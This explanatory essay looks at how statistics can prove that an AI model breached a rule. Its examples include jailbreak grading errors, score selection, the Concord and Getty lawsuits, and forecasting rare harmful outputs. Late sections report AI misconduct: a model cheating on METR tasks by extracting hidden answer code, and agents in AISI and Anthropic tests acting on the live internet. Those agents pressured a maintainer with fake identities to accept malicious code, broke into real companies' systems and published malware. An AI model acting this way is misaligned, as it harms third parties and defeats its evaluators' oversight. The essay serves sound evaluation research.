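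Nguyen and colleagues found an error of this kind. They tested eight types of jailbreak on three small open models, including one that translated the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Their simplest grader counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and it scored the translated requests as successful in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A grader that checked how specific and convincing the answer was found four successes, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers were neither refusals nor any help with the request, and another 20 runs scored by the first grader would have repeated the mistake.

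Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two graders does not by itself show which is wrong. In this case, reading the answers explained the disagreement. They also recommend validating the whole process of selecting and grading answers, because choosing the highest-scoring of many answers tends to pick out the grader's mistakes along with real successes.

A grader can also make different kinds of errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader's errors differ between the two systems, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case in which automatic graders often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. An error rate that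 inspectors measured on another model may therefore be wrong for the accused one.

Systematic error limits how much a confirmation run can prove. If errors were random, Kaur's rule would give a successful run a factor of up to about 300,000. But if there is a 1% chance that one of the three prompts misleads the grader every time, an incapable model would pass at least 1% of the time. The factor then cannot exceed about 100, and more repetitions would not raise that limit.

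The remedy is an independent check that would not repeat the grader's mistake. In the simulated network, the inspectors could look at the server logs to see whether the attack changed the files it was supposed to. For a chemical recipe, they would need a chemist to review it. A second language model reading the same transcripts is a weaker check, because both could make the same error if the wording is misleading. Ideally, the expert would also read some transcripts marked as failures, without knowing how the grader had marked any transcript.

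### The best of forty scores

Some red lines may depend on a score, and a search can then mislead even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a rule prohibits releasing a model that can solve at least 50% of a certain class of hacking problems. The inspectors have a test of 100 such problems and 40 configurations (combinations of prompts, tools and settings). Suppose also that the model's true ability is 45% under every configuration, so that it would solve 45% of an endless supply of similar problems.

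Luck moves the score on any one test by about five points in either direction. A single configuration scores 50 or more about 18% of the time. If the 40 results are independent, the chance that none reaches 50 is 0.82 to the 40th power, which is well under 1 in 1,000. The best of the 40 will typically score about 56, and inspectors who report that score as the model's ability will wrongly conclude that a breach occurred.

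This overestimate is called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?*, a 2026 paper on language-model leaderboards, traces the idea through auctions, genetics and clinical trials. It proposes adjusting scores for selection and reporting how probable each model's rank is. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect with automatic tuning programs, which search for the settings that give the best score. Across 11 open models, the score of the winning settings was consistently too high. Adding an ordinary margin of error did not fix this, because the margin was centred on the same inflated score.

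*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to score it, and that it arises even when the model never changes. The inspectors therefore cannot rule out this bias by replying that they never trained the model on the test, so it could not have learned the answers.

The usual fix is to split the test. The inspectors choose the best configuration on 50 of the problems, where the winner will probably score about 60%, and then run that configuration alone on the other 50. Its expected score there is its true ability, 45%. With 50 new problems, it would still reach 50% by luck about 28% of the time, but with 500 it would do so only about 1.4% of the time.

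The inspectors could also keep the whole test and raise the pass mark. Requiring 61 correct answers would hold the chance of a false breach to about 4% across the 40 configurations. But if one configuration really had an ability of 55%, it would reach 61 only about 13% of the time. Retesting on fresh problems is usually better, because it removes the luck without hiding a real improvement. A configuration that really improves a model, as the Naptime scaffold did, will still improve it on new problems. The inspectors may try as many configurations as they like, provided they don't report the score that led them to pick the best one.

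The calculation for 40 configurations assumed that their results were independent, but configurations of the same model tend to solve the same problems. If all 40 gave identical answers, the inspectors would in effect have one configuration, and the chance of a false breach would be 18% again. The true chance will usually lie between 18% and near certainty, and the inspectors can estimate it if they kept every configuration's answer to every problem. Bonferroni's correction remains valid under any kind of dependence, though it becomes stricter than necessary. The split test works however the configurations are related, but the two halves must be separate. It fails if problems in the second half are near copies of problems in the first.

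### Deciding what counts as a success

The scoring rule can change a result more than luck does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

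METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The model's behaviour was the same in each calculation. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, and said 270 hours was far beyond the range its tasks could measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

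If a red line were set at 100 hours, an accuser who counted cheating as success would find a breach, and a developer using the standard method would find a wide margin of safety. Neither would need extra tests to get the answer that suited them. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, METR believed that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A tribunal would have to prefer a scoring rule that the parties had fixed beforehand or, if there was none, ask whether the finding holds under every reasonable rule.

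The right rule also depends on the claim. Reading the hidden answer counts as a failure if the claim is about how long a software task the model can complete, but it may be relevant evidence if the claim is about hacking, since the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. Still, breaking into a scoring program is not the attack prohibited in the invented case, so the inspectors could not count it as one without changing the accusation.

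### The dispute over DNA databases

Courts have faced a similar problem with DNA evidence. Police compare the DNA profile from a crime scene with a database of known people and find a single match. The suspect's lawyers may argue that anyone who searches enough profiles will eventually find a match by chance. These cases are only an analogy for disputes about AI, but the statistical debate about them is unusually well developed.

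In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended a cautious procedure that was effectively a confirmation run. Investigators would use the database match only as a reason to test the suspect at additional places on the genome, and the jury would hear only the figures for those additional tests.

The Council's second report, in 1996, was less strict. Its chapter on statistics, the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, compares a database search to tossing coins. Getting all heads on a single toss of 20 coins, about a one-in-a-million event, is reason to suspect the coins, but even fair coins will eventually land that way if the experiment is repeated often enough. The chapter therefore supports multiplying the probability of a chance match by the number of profiles searched. If the probability is 1 in a million and the database holds 1,000 people, the adjusted figure is 1 in 1,000.

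The same year, *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (Balding and Donnelly, 1996) argued that a match is slightly stronger evidence when it is the only one found in a database search. Balding and Donnelly measure strength by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect left the sample divided by its probability if somebody else did. How the police found the suspect doesn't change how rare the profile is, and the search also rules out everyone else in the database. In one of their examples, the database contains every person on earth and exactly one profile matches. If the laboratory made no error, that person must be the source. Yet discounting a match because the search was likely to find one would make this evidence worthless, since a search of everyone was certain to find a match.

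They add that discounting would let a defence lawyer weaken the case at will. The lawyer could insist on searching another database, find no other match, and then claim that the longer search had made the original match weaker evidence.

In *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, Donnelly and Friedman (1999) attribute the disagreement to the two sides testing different propositions. Multiplying the match probability by the size of the database is appropriate for testing whether somebody in the database left the sample, but a criminal trial is about whether this defendant left it.

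The example has a database of 100,000 people and a match probability of 1 in 10 million. To complete the example, suppose that 10 million people, including everyone in the database, could be the source of the sample, and that nothing else distinguishes them.

- For the proposition that this suspect is the source, the odds before the test are about 1 to 10 million. The match multiplies them by slightly more than 10 million, so they become roughly even.
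- For the proposition that somebody in the database is the source, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, because the database contains 1% of the possible sources. The match multiplies them by only 100, and they also become roughly even.

The two calculations agree because the smaller multiplier goes with much higher starting odds. The mistake is to apply the smaller multiplier to the suspect, whose starting odds were already tiny. Donnelly and Friedman accept that the whole case may well be weaker after a search, because there may be little other evidence against the suspect, but they object to counting that weakness twice.

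The dispute continued for years. The DNA Advisory Board's *Statistical and Population Genetics Issues* (2000) noted that the Board had endorsed the Council's second report. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, replied to a new defence of discounting and said that many statisticians in the field rejected it. *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) observed that both sides were by then using likelihood ratios but still reaching opposite conclusions. Balding and Donnelly seem to have the better argument on the narrow question of a named suspect and an error-free match, because their example of the worldwide database is very hard to answer.

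Balding and Donnelly's argument helps the inspectors only after the success has been verified. They set laboratory error aside, though they acknowledge that a real case has to deal with it. In AI testing, grading error is the main way chance can affect the result. If a DNA laboratory wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons, a search of 100,000 people would produce about 100 false matches, so a single unchecked match would be very weak evidence.

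Another difference is that each failed comparison in a DNA search eliminates a different person, which slightly strengthens the case against the one who remains. In the invented case, all 10,000 attempts test the same model, so the failures are evidence about how often it succeeds.

### When the number of attempts defeats a claim

An accusation based on a long search fails if the search would probably have produced the same evidence from a model that had not crossed the line. Three successes marked by an automatic grader but never checked are evidence of this kind. So is the highest of 40 scores when it comes from the same test used to select it. This is true even if the inspectors are honest and the danger is serious.

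A verified demonstration of a capability can be strong evidence even after many attempts. If the server logs show that the model carried out the prohibited attack, and the method still works on a freshly reset network, an incapable model would almost never have produced that evidence, even in 10,000 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly limit their criticisms to comparisons of success rates, and exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof" by producing examples of bad behaviour.

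A verified attack that nobody can repeat still breaks a rule that the system must never perform the attack, even in a test. But it is weaker evidence of the system's ability than a repeatable attack would be, particularly if the logs show that the system guessed a password.

Even three fully verified successes do little to support a claim about frequency. Kaur calculates that one harmful answer in 520 prompts raises the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only 1.54. Three successes in 10,000 independent attempts reduce those odds by a factor of about 19.

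## How can anyone show how often it happens in ordinary use?

Three successes in 10,000 attempts is a rate of 0.03% among attempts the inspectors chose to make. Most customers ask an AI model for help with things like emails and spreadsheets, and few ever try to break into a network. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often users try the attack and how often it works for them. If one query in a million is an attempt, and users succeed as often as the inspectors did, a billion queries will produce 0.3 successful attacks on average. If users share a prompt that works one time in ten, the same billion queries will produce 100. The inspectors' test doesn't show how many users would try the attack, and it gives little information about how often they would succeed.

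Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but they can't assume it will hold on real tasks, because those don't come from the set. An accuser who makes a conduct claim about ordinary use therefore needs a representative sample, meaning cases drawn at random from a defined population of real uses.

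### Deciding what to count

The population has to be defined precisely enough that anyone could tell whether a given record belongs to it. "Use of the model" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether to include business customers who build the model into their own software, the developer's staff, or the inspectors themselves. The definition also needs dates, because a developer may change its filters from one month to the next.

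The inspectors then sample at random, so that every record in the population has a known chance of selection. They can't take the first million records or the ones that look interesting. A larger sample doesn't correct a biased choice: if they take every record from a single weekend, they may learn the weekend rate very precisely and still know little about weekdays.

The rate also depends on the unit. If 1,000 users each have ten conversations of ten prompts, they send 100,000 prompts. If the model gives 60 forbidden answers, spread over 20 conversations with five users, the rate is 0.06% of prompts, 0.2% of conversations or 0.5% of users. All three are correct, so a rule that sets a limit of 0.1% without naming the unit would leave the parties to dispute which rate applies.

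For song lyrics, a prompt and its answer are a sensible unit to count, since one answer can contain the whole song. A cyberattack may take hundreds of steps, none of them forbidden on its own, so the inspectors would do better to count whole sessions. Counting sessions or users also avoids treating related answers as independent evidence. If 60 answers come from five people, a margin of error that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

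### Five million records about song lyrics

The US copyright suit Concord v. Anthropic is only an analogy, but it contains an unusually detailed worked example. Music publishers allege that Anthropic's model Claude reproduces their lyrics, and they wanted evidence from records of what Claude's users had typed and received between September 2023 and March 2024. Searching all six months of records was technically impractical, so in March 2025 the magistrate judge, Susan van Keulen, ordered a sample. Her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) also barred Anthropic from later disputing that the sample represented the full six months.

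The parties could not agree on the sample size. Anthropic proposed 1 million records. The publishers wanted 24.5 million so that they could analyse rare events as well as common ones, according to *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol for Claude prompts* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright suits. Both sides used a standard formula, which Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, set out for the court in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (2025).

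The formula follows from the way a sample rate varies by luck. If the true rate is p and the sample has n independent records, the standard error of the sample rate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% confidence, statisticians multiply this by z = 1.96 to get the margin of error. For rare events it helps to state the margin as a fraction e of the rate itself, so that a 25% margin on a rate of 4 in 1,000 means 3 to 5 in 1,000. Setting z√(p(1 − p)/n) equal to ep and solving for n gives:

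n = z²(1 − p) / (pe²)

The parties agreed on 95% confidence and an expected rate of 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. With those values, z²(1 − p)/p is about 64,000, and the required sample size then depends only on the margin of error.

| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Anthropic's proposal) | 1.02 million | 61 |
| 11.3% (the court's choice) | 5.01 million | 301 |
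| 5% (the publishers' proposal) | 25.6 million | 1,537 |

The last column shows how much precision the extra records add. For a rare event, the relative margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits, so halving it takes four times as many records. Adding millions of records does little to narrow the margin unless they contain more hits.

At the hearing, both experts accepted that any margin of error from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin, because Claude had given one article a false title and false authors when Anthropic's lawyers used it to format the citations. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), she balanced precision against the burden on Anthropic and chose 11.3%. She therefore ordered 5 million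 prompt-output pairs, each consisting of a prompt and Claude's answer to it.

Those pairs support only limited inferences, partly because the expected rate of 6 in 100,000 was for users *asking* for lyrics. If Claude reproduced protected lyrics in only one in ten of those cases, the sample would contain about 30 infringing answers, and the margin of error on their rate would be 36% instead of 11.3%. The 6 in 100,000 figure was also an assumption, as nobody had taken a pilot sample to estimate it.

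Anthropic also had to draw half the sample, 2.5 million pairs, from the 27 days up to the filing of the suit and the other half from the 156 days after it. This makes it easier to compare Claude's behaviour before and after the suit, but simply averaging the halves would give the wrong rate for the six months. If the rate was 9 in 100,000 before the suit and 3 in 100,000 afterwards, the simple average is 6 in 100,000. If daily traffic was constant, the true rate is 3.9 in 100,000, because most of the use came after the filing.

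Finally, some of the records could have come from the publishers' investigators. If investigators sent 5,000 requests for lyrics during the six months, and the sample took one record in 100, about 50 of their requests would appear in it, which is a lot compared with the 300 expected hits. The court had told Anthropic to identify its own employees in the records, and later ordered the publishers to disclose how many of the sampled prompts were theirs.

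Chen objected to the publishers' sampling plan partly because of the same problem. The publishers had proposed taking records from a fixed set of days around the filing of the suit, when their own testing was especially likely. Chen also pointed out that fixed days could misrepresent weekday and weekend use and miss changes in the product. The court ordered random selection within each period, which addresses most of these objections.

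Anthropic separately produced about 15,000 records by searching the six months for the titles and words of the songs in the suit. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), the publishers insisted that these were not a "sample" in any sense. They were right, because a search for lyrics will mostly find conversations about lyrics. Such a search can still be better than random sampling for finding examples. If the inspectors also know how many records were searched, they can divide the number of confirmed cases by that total to get a minimum rate, since the search may have missed some cases.

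Finding the hits in a random sample is also difficult. The grader in the invented case wrongly counts 0.1% of failures as hits. At that rate, it would flag about 5,000 harmless records out of 5 million, alongside 300 genuine cases, and reporting the raw count would overstate the rate more than seventeenfold. People would have to read the flagged records, plus a random selection of the others to estimate how many cases the grader missed.

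### When the sample contains no cases

A sample with no cases still sets an upper limit on the rate. If each record independently has probability p of containing a case, the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance is 5% when p is very close to 3/n. Finding no cases in 10,000 records therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain no cases less than 5% of the time.

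The 3/n rule assumes that the grader catches every real case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the population that the inspectors sampled. Five million clean records from ordinary customers would put an upper limit of about 6 in 10 million on the rate among those customers, but no limit on the success rate of a skilled attacker, who may not be among them.

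Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a test of whether a developer can declare a capability absent, meaning that it appears at a rate below a safety threshold. The test starts from the assumption that the rate is at or above the threshold, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it. Without that evidence the assumption stands, so a small test with no failures does not count as a pass.

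To reject a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the developer needs 2,995 trials with no successes. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 20,000 trials, the developer could allow up to 12 successes at the same confidence, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time. A test's power is the probability that a model whose true rate is below the threshold will pass. A regulator that demands proof of a low rate should specify the threshold and the confidence level, and a developer would be wise to run far more than the minimum number of trials.

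The word "absent" could mislead a tribunal here. A conduct rule may require only a rate below 1 in 1,000, but a model that succeeds once in 2,000 tries plainly has the capability in the sense that matters to someone guarding against its use.

### Many kinds of user

Developers sell the same model to hospitals, schools, banks and programmers, and it may behave differently for each. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out how much testing it takes to estimate how often a model shows a given behaviour in each of many such settings at once.

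In the worst case, a tester needs as many trials as it would take to test each environment separately. The proof assumes that the environments have no inputs in common and that the model's behaviour in one is unrelated to its behaviour in the others. Its answers to hospitals would then not help predict its answers to banks. Estimating a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 trials, so 100 unrelated environments would take nearly a million. Looking only for the worst environment doesn't help, because the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is.

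The tester needs fewer trials if the environments overlap, because they can draw one pool of prompts and reweight the results for each environment. If coding questions make up 20% of the pool but 40% of a bank's use, each coding result counts double when the tester estimates the bank's rate. The number of trials then depends mainly on how badly the best available pool matches the environment it fits worst, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. This works only when the pool includes every kind of prompt that matters to any of the environments, because reweighting can't make up for kinds of prompts the tester never drew.

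Wu and colleagues also prove a much more pessimistic result about rules with no exceptions. A tester who wants to know how many of all possible inputs make a system fail may miss the failures entirely if they sit together in a small region. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs that are 40 binary digits long. If 2,001 of them cause a failure, a tester who tries 137 million inputs has only about a one in four chance of finding any of the failures. Otherwise, the results look exactly like those of a system that never fails.

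The proof is for simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for language models but do not prove it. The proof also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs and knows nothing about how the system's failures are arranged. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that any number of clean tests could prove compliance with a rule that a system must *never* do something. Compliance with a rule about rates is far easier to show, because failures too rare for a random sample to hit also add very little to the rate.

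### Forecasting from a small test

A developer would like to know the rate before release, when it has no records of ordinary use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict what would happen over tens of thousands.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query will get the model to comply, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether the query succeeded. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still comply once in a million tries. The largest probabilities matter most because a few unusually effective queries account for much of the risk. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability found so far tends to rise, and in their data it rose at a fairly regular pace.

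In a simplified example of the extrapolation, if the best query in 100 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries grew tenfold. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the best query in 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. The actual method converts the probabilities to a scale on which this pattern is a straight line, fits the line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it.

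Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. In a safety forecast, being too low is a worse fault than being too high. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

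The forecasts of the worst query missed by a factor of about 50 on average across all settings, which suggests that a minority missed by much more. The method relies on only ten values, so an unlucky test set can make its forecasts inaccurate. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key word. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

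The researchers also forecast how often models given different developer instructions would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were more accurate, but the researchers acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may not be a good guide to what it does when it can act freely.

None of these experiments used a real deployment. The largest forecast covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, but forecasting a billion real queries from 1,000 test queries requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population. The researchers did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal, or customers who find new uses for a model. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, which would help more with ordinary customers than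 with attackers.

A forecast of this kind predicts what a model is likely to do, so a breach finding can't use it as proof that the model has already done it. The forecast could support a claim that a model exceeds a permitted rate if it were hundreds of times over the limit, but with errors of this size, a forecast at twice the limit would prove very little. Jones and colleagues also give a reason not to use a deliberate search instead, which is that it may find behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice, or miss behaviour it was not aimed at.

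### When a tiny rate still matters

Even a very low rate can produce many incidents when a system has many users. For each rate, the table shows the expected number of cases in a billion queries, and how many randomly chosen records inspectors would need to check, without finding a case, to rule out that rate at 95% confidence.

| Rate per query | Expected cases in a billion queries | Clean records needed |
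|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion |

At the rate the parties assumed in the Concord case, a billion queries would include 60,000 requests for lyrics. Even if a sample of 5 million contained no cases, there could still be 600 in a billion. In the last row, the sample would have to be larger than the deployment, so random sampling is useless and the inspectors would have to search everything.

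Whether a red line should limit the rate of incidents or their number depends on the harm. Ten working designs for a biological weapon in a billion queries would be a disaster, so a rule against them should cap the number of incidents or forbid them outright. A permitted rate would allow more incidents as the product became more popular. For lesser harms, such as leaked song lyrics, a rate may be fairer, because under a cap a large developer could breach the rule merely by having more customers than a careless small one.

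If a rule forbids each individual act, the accuser may not need a rate. The publishers argue this in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). They allege that Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs in the suit, and that a copy supplied to an investigator infringes copyright like any other. This is one party's argument, which the court was due to hear on 21 October 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. The same reasoning would apply to a red line that forbids every instance of a behaviour, even in a test.

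### What user logs miss

Records of use are the best evidence of ordinary conduct, but they are full of other people's private conversations. In the Concord case, Van Keulen held that Claude's users had a privacy interest even though Anthropic had warned them that it might disclose some data. Her March order let Anthropic replace customers' names with anonymous labels, as long as each label stayed linked to that person's prompts and Anthropic kept a key, so it is still possible to count users as well as prompts. In August 2025 the court refused to give the publishers the names of people who had asked for lyrics, Law360 reported. Inspectors investigating weapons or cyberattacks might have a stronger need for names, because a security researcher's request can look identical to a criminal's.

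A developer may also delete records before anyone asks for a sample. In July 2026 a federal judge in California told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million randomly selected Claude prompts and outputs, along with records containing relevant terms, for litigation over lyrics (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026). A treaty or statute that relies on rates of use would need a similar duty to preserve records that applies before a dispute begins.

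Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers without leaving a record with the developer. The developer's logs may therefore miss the users who most want to avoid being watched. Even complete logs usually end with the model's answer, so they may show that somebody received instructions for an attack but not whether that person carried it out.

Past records also cannot contain uses that nobody has tried yet. The Concord sample ends in March 2024, so it doesn't show how later versions of Claude respond to lyric requests or how users have changed their prompts since. Fresh samples would catch gradual changes, but a newly published jailbreak could make the 3/n limit from last month's records obsolete within hours.

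## When is it a good defence that the test was unrealistic?

An accuser without records of ordinary use may have only test results. The developer can accept that the results are genuine and still object that no real user would have produced them. The High Court in London considered this kind of objection in Getty Images v. Stability AI, decided in November 2025. The case concerned trade marks and copyright, so it is only an analogy for a dispute about a red line. But the judge had to decide, one type of prompt at a time, which tests were evidence of real use.

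### Getty's watermark experiments

Getty Images licenses photographs and displays them with a visible watermark, either "Getty Images" or "iStock". Some of those photographs were in the training data of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, and the model sometimes generated images with a distorted copy of the watermark. Getty claimed that these copies infringed its trade marks.

Getty had to prove, for each version of the model, that somebody in the UK had probably generated at least one image with each watermark. Stability argued that Getty could not prove any real UK user had ever seen a watermark. It did not argue that a few cases would be too trivial to count, so Getty did not need to show how often users generated such images.

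Part of Getty's evidence came from experiments in which its expert witness, Professor Farid, and its lawyers tried to make the model draw watermarks. Stability dismissed the experiments as "wilful contrivance". The judge, Joanna Smith, sorted the prompts by type:

| Type of prompt | Example | Did she accept it as realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Getty's own captions, word for word | A 63-word caption about Barack Obama reviewing troops in 2014 | No |
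| Getty's captions, reworded by ChatGPT | The same kind of scene in other words | No |
| New prompts in the style of Getty's captions | A named footballer celebrating a win, with the date and stadium | No |
| Short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art" | "Vector art spaceship" | Yes |

Both sides agreed that the experiments could help Getty only if the prompts resembled those of real users. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments an "adversarial attack" but did not mean this as a criticism. He considered them valid as "a proof of existence", meaning a test of whether any prompts produce watermarks. The two experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Stability's test used 1,000 random prompts from a public collection and produced no watermarks. Brox accepted that this test probably understated how common they were, since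 artists may be overrepresented in the collection. Neither side had run an experiment large enough to estimate the rate.

The argument about captions depended on what users actually type. Getty showed that customers of its own image generator sometimes paste in its captions. In a set of 470,000 prompts, 690 shared at least five words with a caption, or about 15 in every 10,000. Stability produced a random sample of 10,000 prompts from its own users, using a procedure Getty had agreed to. The only match of five words or more was "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase a user could easily think of without seeing a Getty caption. Smith concluded that there was no real evidence of Stable Diffusion users copying captions. She also rejected the reworded captions, because a user would have to find a caption before rewording it. She rejected the prompts in the style of captions because their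 odd structure seemed to depend on knowing Getty's house style.

Smith needed surprisingly little evidence to accept the short prompts. In August 2022 a user posted pictures with iStock watermarks online, along with a prompt that began with "vector art". Getty had only one real example for "news photo", a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and it came from a version of the model that was not part of the case. Smith inferred that people in the UK would have used the phrase too, since users often add stock phrases to make images look realistic. Getty's experiments showed that the phrase could produce watermarks in five of the versions at issue. User complaints and Stability's concessions about the older versions supported the same conclusion.

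But the two newest versions produced no watermarks in about 2,600 attempts with specially designed prompts. Separate experiments for Getty's copyright claim produced four, but one of the prompts used contained the words "Getty Images", and the others were captions or a reworded caption. Smith found no evidence that any real UK user had generated a watermark with either version, and she dismissed the trade mark claim against both. She noted that Stability held more than 243 million images made by users of one of its services, and that Getty had chosen not to analyse or even sample them, apparently because of the cost.

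Getty therefore won only on older versions of the model, and Smith called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She tied each finding to particular images. One of them, a picture of spaceships, appears to have come from Getty's own "vector art" experiments, so an image that the accuser set out to produce could support a finding if the prompt was realistic. The four images from the newest versions supported no finding, but they would have proved a breach if the rule had been that the model "must not be able to" draw a watermark.

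Mondaq reported that Smith later allowed Getty to appeal against her ruling on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. It was apparently still undecided on 23 November, when Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) called it "current". The appeal is about copyright, so it does not reopen the question of which prompts were realistic.

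### Tests that reached real systems

Getty's experiments produced only pictures, but in 2026, tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) affected real people and companies.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

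Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35. Treating 21% as a rate would be a mistake, even for this one challenge, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

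The developer replies that these were not the conditions of a normal product. As Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. AISI concedes that the models are not on sale in that configuration and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. A mistake in AISI's instructions for some runs also led the agent to wrongly treat the challenge as having no permitted solution. But in other runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

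Customers rarely use the settings AISI used, but evaluators often do. Whether the test was "unrealistic" therefore depends on which activities the red line covers. If it covers only products on sale, the test was unlike anything it regulates. If it also covers what developers and testers do with a model before release, AISI's runs were among the activities it regulates.

Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests a few days earlier. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, across six runs, in which models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve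 a hidden piece of information. They had also been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. In one incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in 12. The second rate is nearly two thousand times the first, but this is very weak evidence about how the models differ. AISI repeated one hard challenge with the internet switched on. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a connection was possible, and Anthropic did not say how many runs had one. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

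The count of three incidents was also too low. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare in Anthropic's own work, but the transcripts are not a representative sample of what customers do.

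### Whether the test misled the model

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blamed the way companies procure and run evaluations, since one outside partner had built all four tests. This is a version of the defence that the test was unrealistic, in which the testers gave the model false information and it acted reasonably on that information.

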